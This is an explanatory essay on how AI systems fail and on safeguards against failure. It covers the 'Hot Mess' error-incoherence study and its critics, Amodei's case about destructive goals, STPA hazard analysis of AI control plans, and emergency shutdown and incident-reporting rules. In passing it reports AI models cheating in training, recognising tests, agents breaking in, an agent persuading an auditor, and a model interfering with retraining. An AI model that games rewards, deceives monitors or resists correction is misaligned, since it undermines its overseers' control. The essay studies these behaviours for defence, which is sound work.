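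None of these measures detects whether a system has a goal. Ariane 5's two guidance units had no aim of their own, but both would have failed on every repeat of the same flight, so their incoherence would have been 0.

### Longer reasoning and larger models

The models included Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, which were among the leading models in summer 2025. More capable ones have appeared since. The tasks were difficult science questions (GPQA), questions from many subjects (MMLU), 500 real programming problems (SWE-Bench Verified), and questions about safety-related attitudes such as a wish to survive. Hägele and colleagues collected at least 30 results for each question or problem. For GPQA and MMLU, they used ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt and collected three answers with each, so part of the variance comes from changes to the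 prompt.

When researchers asked Sonnet 4 a question about being disconnected, its choice switched between two options from one attempt to the next. They picked this example because its variance was among the highest in the data. A model with a firm aim of staying switched on would presumably have answered more consistently, unless it was hiding that aim.

The clearest finding is that errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions, in every task and for every model. Models often reason for longer on harder questions, so Hägele and colleagues also split the attempts at each question or problem into a shorter and a longer half. The two halves were about equally accurate, but errors in the longer half were much more incoherent. The two models in the table also had the same accuracy but differed in how incoherent their errors were.

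The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easier groups of questions, but less consistent errors on the hardest group, because bias fell faster than variance as size increased. Gemma3 models showed a similar pattern, while larger Llama3 models were not more incoherent than smaller ones on the hardest MMLU questions. Reasoning length predicted incoherence better than model size did.

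In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that finds the lowest point of a mathematical function step by step. Bias again fell faster than variance as model size increased. They concluded that the models learned the right target before they learned to pursue it reliably.

Hägele and colleagues reduced incoherence by averaging several answers from o4-mini. With *E* answers, the variance fell to about 1/*E* of the original and the bias stayed the same. For the model that fails each question 30 percent of the time, averaging three answers would leave a squared error of 0.16 (0.09 from bias and 0.07 from variance), and incoherence would fall from 0.7 to about 0.44. The researchers note that averaging is often impractical for an agent, because it cannot undo its actions and try again.

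### The dispute over the paper

*Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a critical post published soon afterwards, mainly objects that readers will take "incoherence" to mean muddled behaviour. It is right about the word. The post gives the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. If the second figure is the squared bias, these are almost exactly the values for a model that succeeds 999 times in 1,000. Its incoherence is 0.999, although most people would call it extremely reliable. A broken model that always gives the same wrong answer is perfectly coherent by the same measure.

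Another objection is that the questions may explain the effect of length. A long argument can make any of the possible answers look plausible, while a short one may support only one or two, so longer attempts would vary more even on the same question, whichever model produced them. Comparing the shorter and longer halves does not rule this out. Users would still face less predictable errors after long reasoning, but the result would be weaker evidence about how the models themselves work.

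Some readers thought the finding was trivial because harder tasks cause more mistakes, but more mistakes do not automatically increase measured incoherence. If a model's success rate on a question falls from 90 to 50 percent, its incoherence on the unit-test measure also falls, from 0.9 to 0.5.

The critics were more persuasive about model size and future systems. The post points out that Gemma3's errors became more coherent with size in four of the five groups of questions. It also argues that the imitation experiment provides "approximately no evidence" about superintelligent systems, because the small models missed the target through lack of ability, not because they were pursuing a different one. A model that hid a goal of its own would be even harder to detect from its errors, because it could answer test questions correctly whenever possible and its remaining errors would look like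 ordinary mistakes.

Hägele and colleagues also argued on theoretical grounds that incoherence is to be expected, because systems that steadily pursue one fixed objective make up a vanishingly small part of all systems that change over time. The post replies that the same is true of systems that produce grammatical English, yet training creates them. One of the researchers agreed and said the point was that developers have to work for any such property. He added that companies try hard to reduce total errors but do not try to influence how the remaining errors divide between bias and variance. The distinction is fair, but it does not settle whether bias or variance will shrink faster in future models.

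Another team member wrote that the team agreed with some of the criticism. He suggested that "cross-sample error-consistency" would have been a more precise name, and said that some of the writing had overstated the implications for superintelligence. The researchers revised their blog post and apologised for writing it in a hurry. They replaced the claim that greater size does not bring "supercoherence" with a narrower one about errors, and described the relationship with intelligence as inconsistent. They also added a section on the limits of their method, which needs tasks with well-defined answers and cannot confidently measure hidden objectives. The published abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI*, for the ICLR 2026 conference, uses the term "error incoherence".

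The revised post still presents the results as "a piece of evidence" that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of an unintended goal. In its example, an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. The evidence for this prediction is weak, but the finding about length is solid for the models and tasks in the study, and even the critical post accepts that the team could have honestly reported it.

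The researchers name an important exception, which is when developers reward the wrong thing. The objectives in their own tasks matched what people wanted. If the objective is wrong, a more capable model will come closer to doing exactly what it is rewarded for, and its remaining errors will be consistent, so Wiener's bottle factory, for example, would go bankrupt every time.

### Destruction without a drive for power

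Amodei is similarly concerned, but for different reasons. Models have already deceived people, flattered them and cheated, so he rejects the view that training AI systems to follow instructions keeps them from becoming dangerous. He also rejects the claim that powerful AI will inevitably seek power. That claim usually rests on the idea that power helps with almost any task, so a system trained on many tasks will learn to seek it. Amodei thinks this mistakes a vague argument for proof. He wrote that people who do not build AI systems daily are "wildly miscalibrated" about how often neat theories of their behaviour turn out to be wrong. If he is right, that is also a reason to doubt neat theories that predict AI will be safe.

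His own argument is that training produces many strange behaviours, for many reasons. Some of them will be persistent and focused, and some will be destructive. If a capable system has a behaviour that is both, the result could be a catastrophe, and nobody has to know beforehand how it would arise. He gives several possibilities:

- A model learns from science fiction that AI systems rebel, and comes to expect this of itself.
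- It takes a moral idea to an extreme, and decides that humanity deserves to die because people eat animals.
- It concludes that it is playing a video game in which the aim is to defeat everyone else.
- Training gives it a personality that people would call paranoid or violent in a human.

Amodei writes that none of these is exactly power-seeking. Most would still be misaligned goals in the sense used here, because the system would consistently pursue an end its developers did not intend. His argument does not assume a drive for power, but it still requires a persistent destructive aim. It matters to the wider case because such an aim could be an unpredicted accident of training.

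The best evidence for this concern comes from an Anthropic experiment in which a model learned to cheat and then misbehaved in other ways. Amodei explains that the company told the model not to cheat but trained it in environments where cheating was possible. By his account, the model decided that it must be a bad person. Anthropic solved the problem by telling the model to cheat whenever possible because this would help the company understand the environments. Few people would have guessed that permission to cheat would improve a model's conduct. Amodei fears that training contains many more such traps, and that some will become apparent only when it is too late.

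He also argues against relying on several AI systems to keep one another in check, because companies use similar training methods and their systems may fail in the same way at the same time. Tests before release also offer limited reassurance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised some of its tests, and another model behaved worse when researchers altered its internal activity so that it treated a test as real.

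Some people who are more worried than Amodei say he misrepresents them. The blog post *On The Adolescence of Technology* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent proponent of the view that superintelligent AI would be disastrous, as saying that his argument never required a single narrow goal. In his view, writers describe a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips because that example is easy to explain, but a machine with a hundred different goals would be just as dangerous. The post adds that the messy, humanlike behaviour of today's models reflects their limits and should disappear as models improve.

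On that view, deliberate action would replace accidents in more advanced systems. Hägele and colleagues' results do not settle this, because a system can become much better at long tasks while its remaining failures become more random. Their results are therefore compatible with Amodei's expectation that coherence over long tasks will increase.

### Objections to the argument

The argument applies to lifts and aircraft as well as AI, because every complicated technology has failed in ways that nobody predicted. It is a reason to pay attention to these technologies, not to reject them. Aviation authorities require catastrophic failures to be extremely rare, and people still fly. Similarly, it would not make sense to ban robotaxis just because they fail in new ways, when Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

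The argument applies with more force to AI. Engineers have decades of records on lifts, and a fault in one lift usually affects one building, while a fault in a widely used model can appear in every copy. But a simple program that sorts holiday photos needs little attention, even if nobody can predict its mistakes, because it has almost no power to do harm.

A harder objection to answer is that people notice and correct accidents, whereas a system with its own goal may resist correction. After the Ariane 5 explosion, ESA could change the guidance software without the software resisting. A capable system trying to preserve its goal might behave well during tests and interfere with retraining. This is a good reason to consider a misaligned goal more dangerous than ordinary error in a system of the same ability.

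But correction takes time, and it begins only when someone notices the problem. Total harm is roughly the damage per hour multiplied by the number of hours before someone stops it. Suppose one fault costs $1 million an hour and engineers fix it in five hours, while another costs $10,000 an hour and goes unnoticed for seven months, or about 5,100 hours. The first costs $5 million and the second $51 million. Anthropic took about seven months to discover the January break-in, although the agent had not tried to hide anything. Some harm also cannot be reversed, as at Dhahran, where the corrected software arrived a day too late.

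Fixing one accident may do little to prevent the next if it has a different cause. Waymo could not have learned from the recall of Cruise's cars that dark traffic lights would be a problem. A history of successful repairs is therefore reassuring only as long as each new failure is small enough to survive.

The remaining objection is that studying accidents leaves researchers less time to study misaligned goals. Hägele and colleagues think their results make research on reward hacking and badly specified objectives more important relative to research on constraining a perfect optimiser. Sohl-Dickstein went further in 2023 and suggested worrying less about existential risk from errors in an AI's values. Because the evidence is disputed, Hägele and colleagues' more cautious recommendation is easier to defend.

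How to divide research effort depends on how much harm each kind of disaster would do, as well as how likely it is. Suppose a disaster from a hidden goal is one-tenth as likely as one from an unpredicted accident but would do 100 times as much harm. Its expected harm is then ten times as great, and it may deserve most of the attention if research can reduce the risk. If it would do only five times as much harm, the accident has twice the expected harm. Nobody can currently measure either ratio, which is a reason to work on both problems. Some of the work is the same, since a properly isolated test environment contains an agent whether it is pursuing a hidden goal or making a mistake.

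## Safeguards that do not depend on naming the failure

Cruise could have prohibited its cars from driving with a person underneath, even without predicting how someone would get there. Harms are usually much easier to list than the ways they come about. Some safeguards therefore start from the harm and work backwards, and others limit the damage from a failure whatever its cause.

### Working backwards from the harm

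Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method that engineers use in aviation, defence and the car industry. The standard guide is the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018). The method treats accidents as failures of control. A controller, which may be a person, a team or a program, sends commands to the process it controls and gets information back. It chooses commands based on its model of that process, and the model can be wrong.

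In training slides, Thomas (2024) gives the example of a spacecraft whose legs vibrated as they unfolded during landing, which produced a touchdown signal. The computer treated the signal as a landing and shut off the engines. The craft was still 40 metres up, according to slides from INCOSE, a professional society for systems engineers.

The analysis has four steps:

1. Name the losses, which are the outcomes people want to avoid, and the hazards, which are states of the system that lead to a loss under bad conditions. Each hazard implies a rule, such as "the engines must not stop in the air".
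2. Draw who controls what, including managers and regulators, with every command and all the information that comes back.
3. For each command, ask when it would be unsafe. It might be missing when needed, given when it does harm, given at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or last too long or too short a time.
4. Ask how each unsafe command could come about. The controller may have a false belief, get information late or lack the authority to act.

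In the third step, analysts ask the same four questions about each command instead of trying to imagine accidents. For a system with 20 commands, that makes 80 questions.

### An agent that edits supplier records

Suppose a company lets an AI agent tidy its supplier records by correcting addresses, changing bank details and merging duplicates. The company could lose money by paying the wrong firm, or lose information it can't recover. One hazard is a wrong change in the records that nobody knows about. The agent sends commands to the database, which confirms each one. An accounts manager reads a log of the changes and can pause the agent.

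| How a command can be unsafe | Agent merges two records | Manager pauses the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Missing when needed | A duplicate remains and the company pays a bill twice | Wrong changes continue |
| Given when harmful | Two firms with similar names become one | The agent stops after changing a supplier's name but before changing its bank account |
| Wrong time or order | The merge happens before the agent has copied the older record's notes | The pause comes after the nightly payments |
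| Wrong duration | The merge stops halfway, and some invoices belong to no supplier | The pause lasts so long that suppliers go unpaid |

The explanation in the fourth step might be that the wrong merge happened even though nothing broke. The agent matches records by name, the database confirms that the merge succeeded, and the manager sees a log full of successes. One remedy is a separate program that refuses to merge records with different tax numbers.

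Delays in logging also let mistakes accumulate. If the agent makes ten changes a minute and the log arrives 30 minutes late, the agent can make 300 changes before the manager can learn of the first mistake. If the agent has to stop after every 50 changes until someone has checked a sample, at most 50 can go wrong before a check. This limit works for any kind of mistake the checker can recognise.

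### What the method found in AI companies

Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied the method to a published plan for using an untrusted AI agent in a company's own research. Under the plan, automatic monitors and human auditors would stop the agent from sending out secret code. Mylius found several ways this could fail, involving people and procedures as well as software. Staff might notice an attempted theft but delay the shutdown to finish urgent work, because the security team can't overrule research managers. The agent might persuade an auditor to approve something suspicious. Resetting the agent's memory might fail, and nobody would check whether it had worked.

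The comparison favours STPA, because the plan was only a sketch and was not presented as complete. Mylius also accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same causes. But AI companies' public safety policies mention workshops and expert discussions, not a systematic method.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, used STPA and two related methods to study an imaginary AI company that lets an agent write its internal code. They based the company on public documents from real developers. They rejected older techniques such as fault trees, which trace an accident back to failed parts and can miss harmful interactions.

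They first checked who was responsible for each of the companies' published commitments. Four tasks had no named owner: keeping access rules up to date, assessing catastrophic risk, pausing or restricting a model, and reporting incidents. The documents named someone who could expand a model's use but nobody who could reduce it. They then used STPA and found that an order to stop the agent could arrive too late because a warning was waiting in a queue or the decision took too long.

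The third method is to look for trouble in ordinary work, where nothing fails. In the imaginary company, the same policies govern the programmers, the agent, the code reviewers and the monitors. Busy staff may grant an exception or turn off an alert that has never found a problem. Each change is reasonable, but together they weaken all the safeguards at once, like a common-mode failure that develops over months. A model upgrade can have the same effect overnight, because the monitors are still tuned to the old model.

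Carlucci and colleagues did not establish that any of this happens in a real company, and the owners they could not find may exist without the public knowing. They did not rank their findings because they had no data on how likely or severe each problem was. A company that used such a list would have the same difficulty NASA had with its thousands of shuttle waivers.

Some evidence from other industries suggests that the method is worth the effort. Mylius describes a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects. Finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That judgement was made with hindsight, and one of the two people who reported it co-wrote the STPA handbook. In a trial by the Japanese space agency, STPA found everything a fault tree analysis had found, plus software errors, design flaws and hazardous interactions,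 according to slides by Kim.

Analysts can still miss the cause of a hazard if they don't know that two things, such as insecure code and hostile answers, are connected.

### Limits and pauses

An operating limit is a written condition that must hold for a system to act. If the crew at Dhahran had been told to restart the Patriot every 20 hours, they would not have needed to know about the error in its clock.

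Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, used STPA to write such limits for an agent that resolves calendar conflicts. In their example, a user adds an appointment at a sexual health clinic, and the agent moves a work meeting and tells a colleague why. The calendar and email tools both work correctly, but together they reveal a secret. Doshi and colleagues proposed that a separate program check every action against four kinds of rule:

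- It blocks some actions, such as emailing private details to people who were not invited.
- It requires others, such as telling every participant about a change.
- It allows routine actions without asking.
- It asks the user to confirm unclear or important ones.

They tested the idea in a simplified mathematical model. An automatic search quickly found ways for private information to leak without the rules, but found none once the rules were added, and the agent could still reschedule meetings. These results are preliminary because the search covered only sequences of limited length. The rules also work only if someone has correctly labelled what is private. Limits weaken as exceptions accumulate, so Carlucci and colleagues suggest that auditors check how many exceptions exist and how old they are.

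Confirmation by a person is less reliable than it sounds. Doshi and colleagues note that people who get too many requests become used to them and pay less attention. During the blackout, Waymo's staff could not answer requests fast enough.

The best evidence for automatic pauses is still the five-second halt in E-mini trading in 2010. A pause works only if stopping is safe. A stopped robotaxi can block a fire engine, and a records agent paused partway through an update can leave a supplier's new name beside the wrong bank account. Designers therefore need to decide what the system must finish or undo before it stops.

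In November 2026, California published recommendations for stricter AI laws, including a power to shut down whole models in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Officials could order a shutdown if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The order would take effect at once, though the developer could challenge it in court. The legislature has not yet approved the recommendations.

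Developers would also have to demonstrate that they can shut their models down, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The demonstration could matter as much as the power itself, because an untested stop command may not work. In Anthropic's January incident, a configuration error had disabled the command for ending the task.

### Releasing a little at a time

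A developer can give a new version to 1 percent of users, then 10 percent, then everyone, and keep the old version ready. This can limit the harm from a fault that nobody has thought of, as long as someone notices and reports it.

Suppose a fault harms a share *p* of conversations, and a share *r* of the people harmed report it. By the rule from the section on testing, the developer has a 95 percent chance of receiving at least one report after

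*n* ≈ 3 ÷ (*p* × *r*) conversations.

By then the fault has harmed about *n* × *p* people, which is

3 ÷ *r*.

If one victim in ten reports a fault, it harms about 30 people before the developer can expect to hear of it, whether the fault is common or rare and whether the release is small or full. A small release limits the further harm while the developer investigates. Suppose people have 100 million conversations a day, the fault affects one in 100,000, and the investigation takes two days. A full release harms another 2,000 people in that time, and a 1 percent release harms another 20.

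Being able to undo a release also matters, and OpenAI could do this when it withdrew the GPT-4o update. But its small trial had not revealed the flattery, because people who enjoy an answer rarely complain about it. If a fraction *r* of uses leads to a complaint, a trial needs about 3 ÷ *r* uses to have a 95% chance of producing at least one, and that number becomes enormous when *r* is close to zero.

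A small release also misses failures that appear only at full scale. Waymo could have tested eight cars in a blackout without overloading its staff. And some actions are hard to undo. The company with the supplier records can restore yesterday's backup, but that would erase every correct change made since and would not recover a payment to the wrong firm. It needs a log that lets it reverse changes one at a time.

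### Recording what happened

Recordings from Israel revealed the Patriot's drift, and saved transcripts revealed the break-ins by Anthropic's agents. But someone has to read the records soon enough to act. Carlucci and colleagues found that Anthropic and OpenAI describe checking their internal coding agents after a session ends. By then, an agent's change may already be in use.

Reviewers can also rely too much on the agent's account of its work. A programmer who reads the agent's explanation along with its code tends to check whether the two agree, instead of judging the code on its own merits. The monitor that accepted Mythos 5's claims about a simulation had a similar weakness.

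Carlucci and colleagues want regulators to collect figures on how safeguards perform over time, such as the delay between an alert and an intervention, or the number of changes per reviewer. Auditors would see the full data in confidence, and the public would get summaries, since the details could help attackers. The auditors need to be independent of the companies they audit. Rif Saurous of METR, quoted by CalMatters, says auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies. California's advisers suggested that the state consider assigning auditors itself.

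### How pilots report their mistakes

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, hit a mountain and killed all 92 people aboard. The crew had descended too early after misunderstanding their clearance. Six weeks before, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

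The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded with a confidential reporting system that NASA has run since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can report anything they think was unsafe, including their own errors. NASA has no power to punish them. Its analysts may call the reporter for details, then remove anything that could identify the person. They publish many reports in a searchable database and warn the authorities about urgent hazards.

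People also have a personal reason to report. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it will generally waive the penalty for someone who sent a report within ten days, provided the violation was not deliberate. Crimes and accidents do not qualify.

The aviation reporting system collects warnings before they turn into accidents, and a report does not have to fit a known type of failure. Its effect on safety is hard to measure, because flying became safer for many other reasons too. Since reporting is voluntary, a rise in reports may mean more mistakes or more willingness to admit them.

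### What AI developers must report

According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026), California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, was meant partly to produce this kind of evidence. Developers of the most capable models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. According to the bill's text on CounselStack, each incident report gives the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. The public can also report incidents.

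These reports are exempt from public-records requests, according to the California Legislature's summary of the bill. From 2027 the emergency office will publish anonymised information about them each year, as the law firm McGuireWoods (2025) explains. An annual summary is slower than NASA's alerts, and it may leave out details that other developers need.

The larger problem is which incidents count. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists four kinds: tampering with a model that causes serious harm, a catastrophic risk that comes true, a loss of control that causes injury or major property damage, and a model deliberately evading its developer's safeguards. A catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The break-ins by Anthropic's agents would probably not qualify, since they injured nobody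 and Anthropic found no attempt to hide. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that advocates of stricter rules want a lower threshold for this reason.

The November recommendations would widen the reporting duty and shorten the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours. The wider duty matters more. Anthropic took about seven months, or 210 days, to discover its January incident. If the law had covered it, the shorter deadline would have moved the last day for reporting only from 225 days after the incident to 212.

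Other governments have similar rules. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares California's law with those of New York and Illinois, which also cover incident reporting. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

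None of these duties works like aviation's system, which protects people who admit mistakes, even when nobody was hurt. An AI company that reports an incident may be giving evidence to someone who will sue it. In the same week as the recommendations, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents. Punishing companies for harm is reasonable, but it gives them a reason to interpret "critical" narrowly. A separate confidential channel for near misses could reduce this problem without protecting anyone who caused serious harm.

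Public databases of AI incidents fill only part of the gap. They rely heavily on news reports, so they rarely include near misses inside companies. Victims may also not report an incident because they do not know it happened, like the organisations that had not noticed the break-ins by Anthropic's agents.

### Safeguards that cause accidents

Every safeguard adds something that can go wrong. Boeing's 737 MAX had software that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. In 2018 and 2019, false sensor readings set off this software on two flights, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. According to Kroll and colleagues, Boeing had argued to regulators that a similar system's good record on a military tanker was sufficient evidence of safety. The MAX's version had important differences, which pilots did not know about. Safeguards also contributed to the loss of Ariane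 5, the 2003 shootdown of the F/A-18 and Waymo's gridlock.

The objection is correct, but it applies to some safeguards more than others. If a system has *a* accidents a year, and a safeguard prevents a share *f* of them but causes *b* new ones, the total becomes

(1 − *f*) × *a* + *b*.

A safeguard that prevents 80 percent of accidents but causes one a year reduces ten accidents a year to three. If the system had only one accident a year, the same safeguard would raise the total to 1.2. It may still be worthwhile if the accidents it prevents are much worse than those it causes. Nobody knows how often rare disasters would happen without the safeguard, which is a reason to prefer safeguards that do little damage when they act by mistake.

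Engineers can also include the safeguard in the hazard analysis. STPA requires analysts to identify when a protective command would itself do harm, so someone analysing the Patriot's standby rule would have had to consider what "ready" meant in automatic mode. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) does this for an AI tool that helps engineers carry out STPA. It analyses the language model, the software that checks its answers and the engineer on call as one system, and derives 29 principles, each enforced at a specific point in the code. Analysing the safeguard reduces the problem but can't eliminate it, since the new analysis may also contain mistakes.

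Kroll and colleagues are more critical of audits and paperwork that nobody has shown to reduce harm. They prefer designs that remove the hazard, so that it needs no further control. The company with the supplier records could take away the agent's permission to change bank details. Staff would then make those changes by hand, sometimes incorrectly, but the agent could no longer redirect a payment that way, and the company would have one less thing to monitor.
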